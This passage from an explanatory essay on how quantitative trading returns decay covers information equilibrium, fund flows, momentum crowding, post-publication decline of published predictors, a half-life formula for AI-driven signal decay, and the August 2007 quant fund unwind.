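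They could not prove this for markets in general, but they solved one case exactly, with normally distributed returns and traders who all dislike risk to the same degree. As long as some traders pay and some do not,

$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{e^{2\alpha c}-1}{n}$$

The left side is the share of the information that the price does not reveal. On the right, *α* measures dislike of risk, *c* is now the fee, and *n* is the variance of the part of the return that research can predict divided by the variance of the part it can't. If *n* is 1 and *αc* is 0.05, about 10.5% of the information stays hidden. If the fee falls to a tenth of its original level, 1% stays hidden.

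The randomness of supply does not appear in this equation. When supply becomes more erratic, prices at first reveal less, but this makes research more profitable, so more traders buy it until prices are exactly as informative as before. If research is very cheap, everyone buys it and holds the same beliefs, and trading stops. This is unlikely in real markets because some participants trade for other reasons, such as pension funds that need cash. The result does mean that research can still be rewarded when excess profit is zero, since traders can recover its cost year after year while newcomers would earn nothing extra.

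### Where investors' money goes

A strategy can lose its excess return even if nobody copies it, because investors can bring more money to the firm that uses it. Berk and Green (2004) modeled this for mutual funds in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*. In the model, managers differ in skill, and each finds it harder to beat the market as the fund grows. Investors don't know who is skilled, so they judge from past returns and move money to any fund they expect to beat the market after fees. The new money lowers the fund's expected return, and the inflow stops when investors no longer expect the fund to beat the market after fees.

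If the constructed strategy belongs to one fund manager and investors know how good it is, the manager keeps the whole gain, because skill is scarce and capital is plentiful. The manager could accept $4 billion and charge a 4% fee, which would take all of the $160 million. If the fee were 1%, investors would bring $16 billion and the manager would earn the same amount. The manager would put $4 billion of that into the strategy and $12 billion into a fund that tracks the market. The strategy's $160 million would exactly cover the fees, so the investors would do no better than if they had bought the tracking fund themselves.

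Past returns matter in this model because they change investors' estimates of a manager's skill. With Berk and Green's settings, investors expect a new manager to beat the market by 6.5% a year before costs. If the manager's stock picks do 10 points better than expected in the first year, the estimate rises only to about 7.3%, because one year's result is mostly luck. Investors then add money until they no longer expect the fund to beat the market after costs. Fund size depends on the square of the estimate, so even this small rise makes the fund about 27% larger.

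So a fund whose investors earn only the market return may still have an excellent manager. Berk and Green adjusted the model until it roughly matched how long real funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. The adjusted model implied that about 80% of managers had enough skill to earn back their fees on the first dollar they managed. That estimate depends on the model, and Farnsworth (2025) argues in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)* that the model mishandles changes in fund size that come from investment returns rather than new money.

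Hedge funds fit the model less well, because they can refuse new money and their investors do not always chase recent returns. The model's more durable point is that a firm can use up its own alpha either by letting rivals learn the strategy or by accepting too much outside money.

### When buying strengthens the signal

So far, buying has used up the opportunity because traders had their own estimate of what the asset was worth. If they think the basket is worth $110, they stop buying when it reaches $110, no matter whose buying raised the price. Momentum traders have no such estimate. They buy stocks that have risen recently and sell short stocks that have fallen, and their buying pushes the rising stocks up further.

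Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, calls strategies such as momentum trading unanchored, because traders can't clearly tell from the price how many others are already in the same trade or when to stop buying. Suppose good news raises a stock's true worth from $100 to $110, but most investors react slowly and the price rises only to $104. Momentum traders see the $4 rise and buy. If there are just enough of them to add $6, they bring the price to the right level and earn a fair profit. If there are twice as many, they push it to $116. They see the same $4 rise in both cases, so they can't know which case they are in. When the price falls back to $110, the last to buy lose money, while those who bought early and sold near the top profit from the later buying.

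Extra capital can therefore raise the returns of traders already using momentum until the price turns, so the *b* in the capacity model has the wrong sign for them during that time. Competition is also less reliable at correcting overcrowding in momentum than in strategies based on what an asset is worth. Too much money in those strategies lowers the expected profit, which discourages other firms from entering. An overcrowded momentum strategy can instead have an excellent recent record, which attracts more firms.

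In *Radical Complexity* (2021), Bouchaud, a physicist at the quantitative fund manager CFM, also separates convergent strategies, which close gaps between an asset's price and its worth, from divergent ones such as momentum and trend following. More trend followers should strengthen trends, so crowding might even help them up to a point. But when many managers buy on the same signal on the same day, each pays for the price impact of all their orders together, which Bouchaud and others call co-impact. These costs can wipe out the profit even if the signal predicts prices as well as ever. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) estimated that co-impact had already brought simple factor investing "close to saturation."

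Other momentum traders can therefore help or hurt a trader, depending largely on when they buy. Those who buy later raise the value of what the trader already holds, while those who buy at the same time raise the price the trader has to pay. Since firms often calculate momentum from the same public prices, many of them buy at the same time. The capacity model's conclusion probably holds for momentum in the long run, but for a different reason and with a greater chance of overshooting along the way.

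Bouchaud also points out that the gap in valuation between the stocks convergent strategies buy and the stocks they short had not narrowed for several well-known factors. It should have narrowed if competition had used up these strategies' opportunities. For value strategies, which buy shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts, the gap had widened since 2016 while returns were poor. Bouchaud suspects that investors were leaving. By a rough estimate, withdrawing $250 billion from value strategies over a year would cost a typical market-neutral value portfolio about 20% through price impact alone.

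In the constructed basket, withdrawals cause losses for current holders but raise future returns. Suppose $4 billion is in the strategy, the price is $104, and investors pull out $2 billion, which lowers the price to $102. Everyone still holding the basket loses about 2%, but a new buyer can now expect to gain $8 instead of $6. When money flows in, current holders get an early gain and future returns shrink. A strategy's record therefore tends to look best while the strategy is becoming crowded, and a run of losses can mean that crowding is easing.

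### A formula for the half-life of alpha

The capacity model describes where returns settle but has no clock in it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, propose a formula for the speed of the fall. They assume that a signal's alpha shrinks at a constant percentage rate, as a radioactive material does, and calculate its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value:

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta}$$

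The signal would fade at a rate *θ* without AI, and *δ* is the additional rate due to investors who use AI to find the same signals. The half-life is ln 2, or about 0.693, divided by the sum of the two rates. Meng and Chen set *θ* at 0.012 a month, so with no AI users *δ* is zero and the half-life is 0.693/0.012, or about 58 months. For the half-life to be 18 months, the two rates must add up to 0.693/18, or 0.0385, so *δ* must be about 0.027. AI users would then account for more than two thirds of the decay.

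In the paper, *δ* grows with the number of institutions, the share of them that use AI (set at 70%), how similar their signals are (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), and how aggressively they trade. With price impact held fixed, halving either the share or the similarity halves *δ* and gives a half-life of about 27 months. Raising the share from zero to 35% therefore takes about 30 months off a signal's half-life, while raising it from 35% to 70% takes off only 9 more. The formula implies that each new user shortens the half-life by less than the one before, although Meng and Chen write that each one shortens it "at an increasing rate."

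An AI model retrained on recent prices also learns a weaker signal, because other traders have already exploited it. In Meng and Chen's equations, the retrained model measures the signal at *θ*/(*θ* + *δ*) of its original strength, or 31% with the numbers above. If no new mispricings appeared, firms would be retraining on an ever fainter pattern, so the paper also includes a rate at which they appear.

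Meng and Chen assume the 18 months in their calibration table and work backwards to *δ*, although the abstract presents the figure as something the model implies. The 58 months are an odd baseline for a world without competition from AI, because *θ* is based on how quickly published factors faded, and they probably faded partly because other investors copied them. Price impact is in the denominator of *δ*, so alpha should decay faster in deep markets, where trades move prices little, yet the text explains the term by saying that thin markets speed up decay.

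The empirical part of Meng and Chen's paper does not test the formula either, because it uses calibrated simulations. They generated artificial portfolios with statistical properties matched to real holdings reports, and these became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. They also generated artificial fund returns, in which the median quantitative fund's alpha fell from 3.6% to 1.0% a year. They chose the size of that fall to match a drop in half-lives from about 60 months to 18. The simulations show that the equations can reproduce the proposed pattern, but Meng and Chen acknowledge in their conclusion that a causal link between AI adoption and signal decay has yet to be established.

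The half-life need not be constant. If one new firm a year joins the constructed strategy, its return after costs falls from 4% to 2% in two years, takes four more to reach 1%, and another eight to reach 0.5%. Each halving takes twice as long as the last because each new firm reduces the return by a smaller proportion than the one before. Researchers could in principle use real data to distinguish this pattern from Meng and Chen's, but neither pattern would prove that rivals caused the decline. Lee points out that a shrinking opportunity with a fixed number of firms can produce exactly the same path of returns as a fixed opportunity with a growing number of firms.

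## How fast returns fall after a strategy becomes known

When an academic paper describes a trading strategy, its publication date marks when anyone could copy the strategy. This helps researchers separate the effect of copying from that of an opportunity shrinking for other reasons. They have compared returns before and after publication for hundreds of strategies.

### Before and after publication

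Most later work builds on a comparison in McLean and Pontiff's *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). It covers 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies, including momentum, company size and the ratio of sales to price. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. On average, the original studies used 27 years of data and appeared in a journal 56 months after the data ended. McLean and Pontiff tracked the portfolios for an average of 13 years after publication, up to 2013.

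In the original data the average portfolio earned 0.58% a month. Its return was 26% lower during the gap and 58% lower after publication.

The gap between the end of the original data and publication helps to detect overfitting, which means that part of the original pattern was chance. That part should vanish as soon as the data end, whether or not anybody has read the paper. Copying should reduce returns mostly after publication. McLean and Pontiff therefore estimated overfitting at 26% and attributed the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the research and traded on it. Some traders read papers as drafts, so part of the 26% may also come from copying. If nothing else changed, 26% is an upper limit for overfitting and 32 points is a lower limit for informed trading.

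However, trading also became much cheaper over these decades, and hedge funds multiplied. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each portfolio with the average of all the portfolios in the same month, which removes any decline they had in common. By this measure, returns were 31% lower in the gap and 53% lower after publication, so about 22 percentage points of the decline are attributed to publication instead of 32.

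Changes in trading also point to copying. Short interest is the share of a company's stock that investors have sold short. In the original data, it was 0.14 percentage points higher for the stocks a strategy would short than for those it would buy. After publication, this difference roughly tripled, and trading volume in the strategies' stocks also rose. Before publication, a strategy's returns moved with those of other unpublished strategies but not with those of published ones. After publication, they moved with those of published strategies instead. There is no reason to expect this shift in a chance pattern that nobody trades, but it would make sense if the same funds were trading many published strategies together.

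The decline was uneven. In the first year after the original data ended, returns were as high as before, which is hard to explain by overfitting. They were then more than a third lower for the rest of the time before publication and the first two years after it. In the third and fourth years after publication, they were 70% and 74% below the original level. They were only 35% below it in the fifth year and 58% below it on average after that. Estimates for single years are noisy, so the exact path means little, but copying seems to take a few years to have its full effect.

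### How much of the original return was luck

Suppose a trading rule really earns 0.4% a month. One researcher might measure 0.2% and another 0.6%, and the one who finds 0.6% is more likely to publish. The rule works, but a third of the published return was luck, so investors who use the rule later can expect only 0.4%.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, argue that luck was a small part of the total. They rebuilt 207 published predictors and calculated a t-statistic for each, which is the average return divided by its standard error. The t-statistic exceeded 4 for 74 of the predictors, and a worthless rule would score that high only about once in 16,000 tries. Estimates based on the whole spread of t-statistics put overfitting at 10% to 15% of published returns. The fall during the gap gives a much less precise estimate, which Chen and Zimmermann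 calculate is compatible with anything from no overfitting to 46%, given its sampling error.

Another test looks at years before the original data begin. If a paper was published in 1990, copying it can't explain a low return in 1950. The economist Juhani Linnainmaa told Hedge Fund Alpha that performance was more than 50% lower both before and after the original data, and concluded that the simplest explanation was data mining, the search through many rules for one that fits. The low earlier returns are good evidence that copying does not explain everything, but markets also change, and a pattern missing in 1950 may have developed later. Data mining on that scale is also hard to reconcile with the returns just after the original data end. If half the published return had been luck, half should have vanished at once, but Chen and Zimmermann found that 74% remained over the first three years.

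Falck, Rej and Thesmar tried to predict which strategies would decline most. They rebuilt 72 strategies, dropped 12 that had performed poorly even in the original data, and measured features of the other 60 that an investor could have known at the time. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, summarizes their result as a fall of about 43% after publication, mostly due to overfitting. The fall is in Sharpe ratios rather than returns.

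The year of publication was the best predictor of the decline. Each later year added about 5 percentage points to it, and the year alone accounted for 30% of the variation between strategies. Signs of overfitting accounted for another 15%. Strategies declined further if their formulas used more than two operations, or if their past success depended on a few observations. Removing the most profitable 0.1% of observations lowered the average Sharpe ratio from about 1 to −4. Strategies that traded larger companies, which are easier for arbitrageurs to trade, also declined further, but measures of ease of trading added almost nothing to the prediction once publication year and overfitting were included.

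Falck and colleagues judged that the evidence, on balance, favored overfitting over copying. But their strongest predictor, publication year, fits both explanations, because researchers in later years had already tried the obvious rules and more funds were ready to copy whatever they published. The measures of arbitrage also show how cheaply funds could have traded a strategy, but not how much money they put into it. The study therefore supports a role for overfitting more strongly than it rules out copying.

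### Results from other countries

Patterns that arose by chance in American data should not appear elsewhere. Liu reports that Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen tested 153 factors in 93 countries and found that most of them held up. The strongest factors did weaken after publication, but in a way that fits investors gradually learning the true return. Hou, Xue and Zhang had earlier reported that most anomalies (returns that standard theory doesn't explain) fail to replicate. Chen and Zimmermann reply that the original papers had shown a clearly significant return for only about 26% of the strategies in that test, so many of the supposed failures had no such result to replicate.

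Jacobs and Müller studied 241 anomalies in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Overfitting alone doesn't easily explain this, since a lucky pattern should disappear everywhere. The finding also rules out the simplest account of copying, in which returns fall wherever fund managers can read the research, because managers in Seoul or Milan can download the same papers. The most likely explanation is that most of the money that trades on such research is in American stocks, where trading and short selling are cheap. If so, publication lowers returns only where firms can use the research at scale.

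Falck and colleagues found that Sharpe ratios in eight foreign markets were about half those in the original American data, after adjusting for the smaller number of stocks. Without the adjustment, the fall looked like 90%. Most of their foreign data came from after publication, so they could not tell whether copying had weakened the pattern there or it had never been as strong.

### What a follower could have earned

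Even a real pattern may be worth little to a large firm. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, calculated the median monthly return, before trading costs, of about 200 published strategies:

| Stocks included | Through 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger companies (about 3,000, making up 90% of market value) | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Trading costs would have cancelled the last of these returns. A typical strategy replaces about 40% of its long and short positions each month, so a cost of 0.25% per trade lowers its return by around 0.20 percentage points a month. An investor also couldn't have reliably picked the best strategies, because luck could explain most of the differences between them. The t-statistics of worthless strategies would have a variance of about 1, and the actual variance among larger companies after 2005 was 1.09. Adjusting for luck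 in this way, Chen and Welch lower their estimate of the best strategy's return from 0.66% a month to 0.06%.

The comparison uses the same calendar date for all strategies, regardless of when each became public. The fall in returns therefore combines the effects of copying, cheaper electronic trading and anything else that changed around 2005. It shows how little large firms could still earn from these rules, but is weak evidence about why returns fell.

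Other studies still find positive alpha after publication, which raises the question of why investors have not competed it away. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, point out that to collect the alpha an investor must decide how much to put into the strategy and how much into a market index. The usual calculation picks the best mix with hindsight. They write alpha as

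$$\alpha = \pm\,\sigma\sqrt{\left|S_p^2 - S_m^2\right|}$$

where *S<sub>m</sub>* is the market's Sharpe ratio, *S<sub>p</sub>* the Sharpe ratio of the mix, and *σ* the volatility of the part of the strategy's return that is unrelated to the market. For an investor who buys the strategy, the sign is negative if the mix does worse than the market alone. Suppose *σ* is 10%, the market's Sharpe ratio is 0.4, and the best possible mix would reach 0.5. The alpha is then 3% a year. An investor who puts too much into the strategy and reaches only 0.41 gets an alpha of 0.9%, and one who ends up at 0.38 gets −1.2%.

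Across 177 anomalies, the average alpha after publication was clearly positive with hindsight (t-statistic 9.4). When Gonçalves and colleagues set the mix of strategy and index fund using only data from before publication, the average was close to zero (t-statistic 0.4). Investors therefore had little reason to add a single published strategy to an index fund. Firms that combine many strategies can still profit, but in the paper's model they trade too cautiously to remove the measured alpha. So a return can persist after publication even if everyone knows the strategy and could easily run it.

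*Understanding Alpha Decay* (Pénasse, 2022) shows how the early gain that holders make when money flows into a strategy can also hide the decay by distorting measured alpha. Suppose a portfolio costs $100 and pays $10 a year forever, so it returns 10% when similar assets return 8%, an alpha of 2%. Once other investors notice, they bid the price up to $125, which lowers the return to 8% and the alpha to zero. But the price rise has also given the existing owner a 25% gain. A researcher who averages ten years of returns, ending with the year of the price rise, gets 12.5% a year and an apparent alpha of 4.5%.

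For the most commonly studied anomalies, Pénasse estimates that measured alpha differs from true alpha by about 1.4% a year. A price rise after publication hides part of the decay, while a rise before publication inflates the original return and so exaggerates the decay. The distortion should be greatest for strategies that hold the same stocks for a long time and small for those that replace their portfolio daily. McLean and Pontiff found that slower strategies declined less after publication, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to the University of Luxembourg's *Understanding Alpha Decay with Prof. Julien Pénasse* (2022), popular new products, such as funds marketed on environmental and social criteria, may look artificially good at first because rising prices inflate their returns.

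### Strategies that banks sell

Like strategies described in published papers, the rule-based strategies that banks and asset managers sell to pension funds and other institutions have a known starting date. The sellers advertise each one with a backtest, a simulation of how it would have done in the past. Liu studied 1,726 of these strategies from ten institutions, launched between 2009 and 2025. With returns adjusted to equal volatility, the average strategy returned 4.1% in the simulated year before launch and 1.0% in the first year of live trading.

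A fall of three quarters within a year is too quick for copying to be the main cause. Much of it reflects when the strategies were launched. Liu sorted them by how well others of the same type had done just before launch. Those launched after the weakest periods improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the strongest lost roughly 3.5 to 4.5. Sellers also launch only strategies with attractive backtests.

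Liu then tested for crowding more directly by counting how many strategies of the same type appeared in the same year. The count ranged from 1 to 105, with a median of 10. Strategies from years with high counts did not do worse, either in absolute terms or relative to others of the same type. They should have done worse if competition lowers returns.

This result is weaker evidence against a strong effect of imitation than it seems. Going from 10 launches to 105 made no measurable difference in the first year, but the standard error allows for an effect of about 2 percentage points in either direction, compared with an average decline of 3.1. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats strategies of the same type launched in the same year as separate evidence even though they share one launch count. The comparison with similar strategies also removes any loss they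 all shared, which is the kind of loss crowding would be expected to cause. Liu also had data only on the number of launches, not on the capital behind them.

Over six months, Liu did find that strong backtests predicted live returns better in years with many launches than in years with few. Liu interprets this as short-lived crowding, but the direction of the effect is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

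### Signals from public forecasting models

Firms can now also build strategies on public AI models that forecast prices. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, tracked a strategy built on one of these, TimesFM-v1, from early 2023 to early 2025. Zhang retrained it every week on the latest twelve months of data and simulated trades in American stocks at one-second intervals. The strategy's Sharpe ratio declined steadily, and so did an estimate of the best Sharpe ratio anyone could get from the model. Neither the release of TimesFM-v1 nor that of its successor caused a sudden change.

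Zhang suggests that the market was absorbing the models' signals. The evidence for this is thin, because the decline began before the model came out, when outsiders could not yet have been using it. The smoothness of the curve also means little, since Zhang calculated Sharpe ratios over overlapping periods, which would blur any sudden drop. In an extreme case that Lee gives, consecutive 36-month averages share 35 months, so their correlation is 0.97 even if the monthly returns are completely random. A better test would compare the strategy with a similar one whose model had stayed private.

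Tang and colleagues come closer to such a comparison, though they did not design their study as one. They measured how well several sets of signals predicted Chinese stock returns over five years, using the correlation between each signal and later returns. For Alpha158, a public collection of signals, and for a widely known technical indicator, the correlation fell from between 0.02 and 0.04 to almost zero. Tang and colleagues attribute such declines to crowding. But signals from a genetic program, which evolves formulas by trial and error, weakened just as much. Nobody had published those formulas, so overfitting or a change in the market is a more natural explanation, unless other investors had found similar patterns.

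In its developers' tests, signals from AlphaAgent, which uses a language model to invent original formulas, held steady at a correlation of about 0.02. *AlphaCrafter* (2026) reports similar stability for AlphaAgent and for its own system from January 2024 to January 2026, but a decline for a third system, RD-Agent. AlphaCrafter keeps updating its collection of signals, so its steady average is little evidence of how long any one signal lasts. A firm may care more about that average, but then the cost of finding replacement signals is part of the cost of decay.

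### A range for the speed of decay

The studies use different measures and starting dates, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Type of strategy | Decline | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Published predictors, all US stocks | 50% to 60% | about 5 to 8 years after the original data end |
| Published predictors, larger US companies | about 75%, or everything after costs | between the periods before and after 2005 |
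| Public price signals, Chinese stocks | nearly everything | 5 years |
| One-second trading with a public forecasting model | a steady fall of uncertain size | 2 years |

For slow strategies based on published research, a reasonable estimate is that returns halve five to eight years after the end of the original data, or about two or three years after publication. For short-term signals based on prices, a half-life of one to three years is more likely. If "nearly everything" in the Chinese case means a fall to a tenth of the original level, the half-life was about 18 months. The contrarian rule's returns also declined for years before the losses of August 2007. These ranges are rough, and far fewer studies cover fast strategies.

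Returns from a stock picker's individual ideas fall even faster. *Alpha Decay*, a study of professional managers, found that newly bought stocks stopped earning extra returns within twelve months, although managers held them for 2.2 years on average. The extra returns were lower when more managers were competing or their information was more alike. The study measured individual purchases, and a manager's method can still work for decades even if each purchase earns extra returns for only a year.

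A constant half-life also describes the later years poorly. With the 58-month half-life that Meng and Chen use as their baseline, about a quarter of the original return would remain after ten years, and less every year after that. But McLean and Pontiff found that returns averaged about 42% of their original level from the sixth year after publication onward. Returns seem to fall for several years and then level off, probably because the stocks that are hardest to trade stay mispriced.

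The reason for a strategy's return does not reliably predict how long the return will last. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) found that returns the original papers had explained by risk fell at least as much after publication as the rest, by 79% in one estimate. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant, but there was no sign that a risk explanation protects a strategy. In theory, a return that compensates investors for risk should survive publicity, because learning about it doesn't make the risk more attractive. McLean and Pontiff found the smallest declines among valuation strategies, such as buying shares that are cheap relative to sales, and the largest among strategies based only on prices and trading data, though the latter difference could have been chance.

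Copying accounts for only part of these declines. For published American predictors, subtracting an estimated 10 percentage points for overfitting from the 58% fall leaves 48 points, while the stricter comparison within the same month leaves 22. Trading by people who learned of the research probably removed between a fifth and a half of the original return. These strategies were published in full, and firms do not release the records needed for a similar estimate of secret ones. Secrecy should slow the decline, but someone who learns a secret rule may act on it much faster than journal readers would, as Jane Street alleged its former traders did.

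## The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

Brown (2017) recalled that many quantitative stock funds lost as much in three days of August 2007 as they were supposed to lose in a bad year. Prices turned around on the fourth day. Brown was then chief risk officer at AQR Capital Management, one of the affected firms, according to a disclosure in *How the Next Quant Fund Crisis Will Unfold* (2017).

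Some of the most successful firms lost heavily. Khandani and Lo quote a *Wall Street Journal* article of 10 August, which reported that a key fund at Renaissance had lost 8.7% so far that month, a fund at Highbridge Capital 18%, and the largest fund at Tykhe Capital about 20%. Four days later the newspaper reported that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

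These losses were puzzling because most of the funds were market-neutral and other markets were calm. On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, when the heavy losses began, stock indexes rose in the United States and abroad. Bonds, currencies and commodities traded normally, and no other type of hedge fund reported major losses. The stocks that quantitative funds held moved sharply in price, while gains and losses across the whole market roughly cancelled out.

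### The test strategy and its declining return

Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records, so they calculated what a simple strategy would have earned. They used the contrarian rule described earlier, which buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. With *R<sub>m</sub>* again the average return of all *N* stocks, the profit on day *t* is the sum of each stock's weight times its return that day:

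$$\pi_t = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_{i,t-1}-R_{m,t-1})\,R_{i,t}$$

The rule loses money on a stock that keeps moving in the same direction, for instance while a large holder is selling. One such stock hardly affects a portfolio of more than 3,000. But if the whole portfolio loses heavily, a great many stocks must each have kept moving in one direction, as they would if somebody were closing a large portfolio of them.

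The rule had been getting less profitable for years. The table shows its average daily return before trading costs, taken from an early version of Khandani and Lo's paper, and the leverage a fund would have needed to earn as much as in 1998.

| Year | Average daily return | Sharpe ratio | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | 53.9 | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
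| 2002 | 0.45% | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 11.1 | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to 31 August) | 0.13% | 2.8 | 9.0 |

No fund could have earned the 1995 return of 345% a year, because doing so would have required trading 4,781 stocks every day, and most of the profit came from tiny companies. The smallest tenth of stocks returned 3.57% a day, compared with 0.04% for the largest tenth.

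Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to several causes, including competition, better trading technology and calmer stock prices. Competition grew. In a database to which hedge funds report voluntarily, funds in the two categories closest to this strategy held over $160 billion at the start of 2007, a record.

However, part of the decline came from smaller price steps rather than copying. In 1995 most American exchanges quoted prices in steps of 12.5 cents, which was more than 1% of the average share price among the smallest companies. A closing price that switched between what dealers paid and what they charged would have looked like a reversal of that size. Someone did earn that difference, but exchanges cut the step to one cent in 2001, so much of the profit would have disappeared even if nobody had copied the rule.

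### How much leverage would restore the old return

If a strategy earns half as much as before, a fund can restore its return by doubling its positions without raising more capital. Khandani and Lo's basic returns assume leverage of 2 to 1, so the leverage *L* needed to match 1998 is

$$L = 2 \times \frac{0.57\%}{\text{average daily return in the later year}}$$

For 2006 this gives 2 × 0.57/0.15, or 7.6 (7.8 with unrounded returns). Khandani and Lo suggest that managers did raise leverage this way, to deliver the returns investors had come to expect and to keep up with competitors who were doing the same.

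Extra leverage restores the return but not the Sharpe ratio. The standard deviation of the rule's daily return fell from 0.84% in 1998 to 0.52% in 2006. But a fund that wanted to match its 1998 return in 2006 needed leverage of 7.8 to 1, which raised the standard deviation to 2.0%, more than twice the 1998 level.

The calculation shows how much funds would have needed to borrow, which may differ from what they did borrow. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo say that leverage between 4 to 1 and 10 to 1 was quite common at market-neutral quantitative funds, and that it was highest at funds making fast bets on price reversals. They give no data for this, and only the banks that lent the money could have checked it.

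### Five days in August

Khandani and Lo chose leverage of 8 to 1 as realistic for the week of the losses. Their basic returns already assume 2 to 1, so using 8 to 1 multiplies each return by four.

| Day | Return at 2 to 1 | Return at 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 August | +0.50% | +2.0% |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
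| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |
| Whole week | −0.43% | −1.7% |

The weekly figures are sums of the daily figures, which is appropriate for a fund that resets its positions to the same dollar amount every morning. A fund that let its positions grow and shrink with its capital would have lost about 5.5% at 8 to 1 leverage. In both cases, the weekly result alone would not have looked extraordinary.

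Assuming daily returns were independent and as variable as in 2006, the loss from Tuesday to Thursday was 7.6 standard deviations and Friday's gain was 11.4. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Under a normal distribution, even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Khandani and Lo reply that either extreme returns are far more common than a normal distribution allows, or the standard deviation changes over time and occasionally jumps. Either way, a fund that estimated its risk from years without a large unwind left out the risk of one, which was its most important risk.

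Kane and Enos (2008) published their own firm's returns in *The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity*. Their portfolio lost 4% on Wednesday and another 4% on Thursday, although the standard deviation of its daily returns since January 2005 had been only 0.228%. It recovered some of the loss on Friday and the following Monday. The portfolio held stocks in many countries, and Kane and Enos wrote that no country or sector escaped. These returns support the simulations because they come from a real portfolio with a slower strategy than the contrarian rule, and the losses and the rebound fall in the same week.

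### From one sale to many

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis is that the losses began with the rapid closing of one or more large market-neutral portfolios. To close such a portfolio, a fund sells the stocks it owns and buys back the stocks it has sold short. The sales push some prices down and the purchases push others up, so a market index barely moves. Any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides, since the stocks it owns fall and the stocks it has shorted rise.

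These losses reduce the other funds' capital and raise their leverage. Some funds must then close positions to stay within their lenders' limits, and others choose to do so to follow their own risk rules. Their trades push prices further in the same direction and cause more losses.

A hypothetical example shows how this can multiply a modest shock. Suppose a group of funds has $12.5 billion of capital and $100 billion of identical positions, and lenders allow leverage of at most 8 to 1. Whenever anyone closes $1 billion of these positions, prices move against the remaining holders by 0.1%. Suppose an outsider then closes $10 billion of the same positions.

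| Round | Price move against the funds | Loss | Capital left | Positions the funds must close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | $1.0 billion | $11.5 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 2 | 0.8% | $0.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 3 | 0.6% | $0.5 billion | $10.3 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 4 | 0.4% | $0.3 billion | $9.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| All rounds | 3.5% | $3.1 billion | $9.4 billion | $25 billion |

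The outsider's trades alone would have cost the funds 8% of their capital, but after all the rounds they have lost 25%. If the funds held the same positions with twice the capital, at a leverage limit of 4 to 1, prices would move by only about 1.6% in total and the funds would lose 6.5% of their capital. Halving the leverage cuts the percentage loss by almost three quarters because each loss is a smaller share of capital and forces fewer sales.

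This loop can occur even if lenders don't panic. Kane and Enos point out that it is sensible for one fund to trim its portfolio by 10% when markets become volatile, but if every quantitative fund does so at once, they all suffer heavy losses. No fund could see how many others held the same positions, so none could judge how far prices would move when they all sold.

Several details of the week fit this account. Losses in the simulation were largest among mid-sized companies, reaching 9.3% over three days in the fourth-smallest tenth of stocks. Khandani and Lo argue that fast-trading funds would have concentrated there, because the smallest stocks are hard to trade in volume and the largest offered little profit. On Thursday the S&P 500 index fell by almost 3%, perhaps because ordinary stock funds were now reducing risk too. But the bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three mortgage-related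 funds the same day, and this bad credit news could also explain the fall, so the fall is weak evidence for the loop.

The rebound is better evidence, because prices would have had no reason to recover if investors had learned something bad about these companies or if the strategies had stopped working. A forced sale contains no information about a company's worth, so its effect on the price should fade once the selling stops and other buyers notice the low prices. Kane and Enos think that managers who pick stocks by studying companies held off for two days while prices moved for no visible reason, then bought because the prices were too attractive to ignore.

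### Why cautious funds missed the recovery

A fund that cut its positions during the week kept its losses but gave up part of the rebound. The daily returns above show how much this could cost at 8 to 1:

| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept its positions all week | −1.7% |
| Halved them on Wednesday night | −8% |
| Halved them on Thursday night | −14% |
| Closed everything on Thursday night | −25% |

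The fund that halved its positions on Wednesday night avoided half of Thursday's loss but missed half of a gain twice as large. It could not have known the gain was coming, and keeping the positions would have been ruinous if the selling had lasted another week. Many funds also had no choice, because their stocks traded on exchanges, where lenders could see the losses immediately and demand more collateral within the day. A fund with assets valued once a month might have reached the end of August without a margin call. Khandani and Lo think that public prices also sped up the recovery, because they let outsiders see what had happened and step in.

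This helps explain why reports of the damage differ so much. Quantitative stock strategies almost fully recovered within a few weeks, according to AQR's *The August of our Discontent* (2017), and an index of market-neutral stock funds lost only 0.39% over all of August. Funds that had sold at the bottom did much worse. Few if any funds collapsed immediately, but Brown reports that about a quarter of quantitative stock funds closed a year or more later, and that investors eventually withdrew almost two thirds of the money.

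### What individual trades revealed

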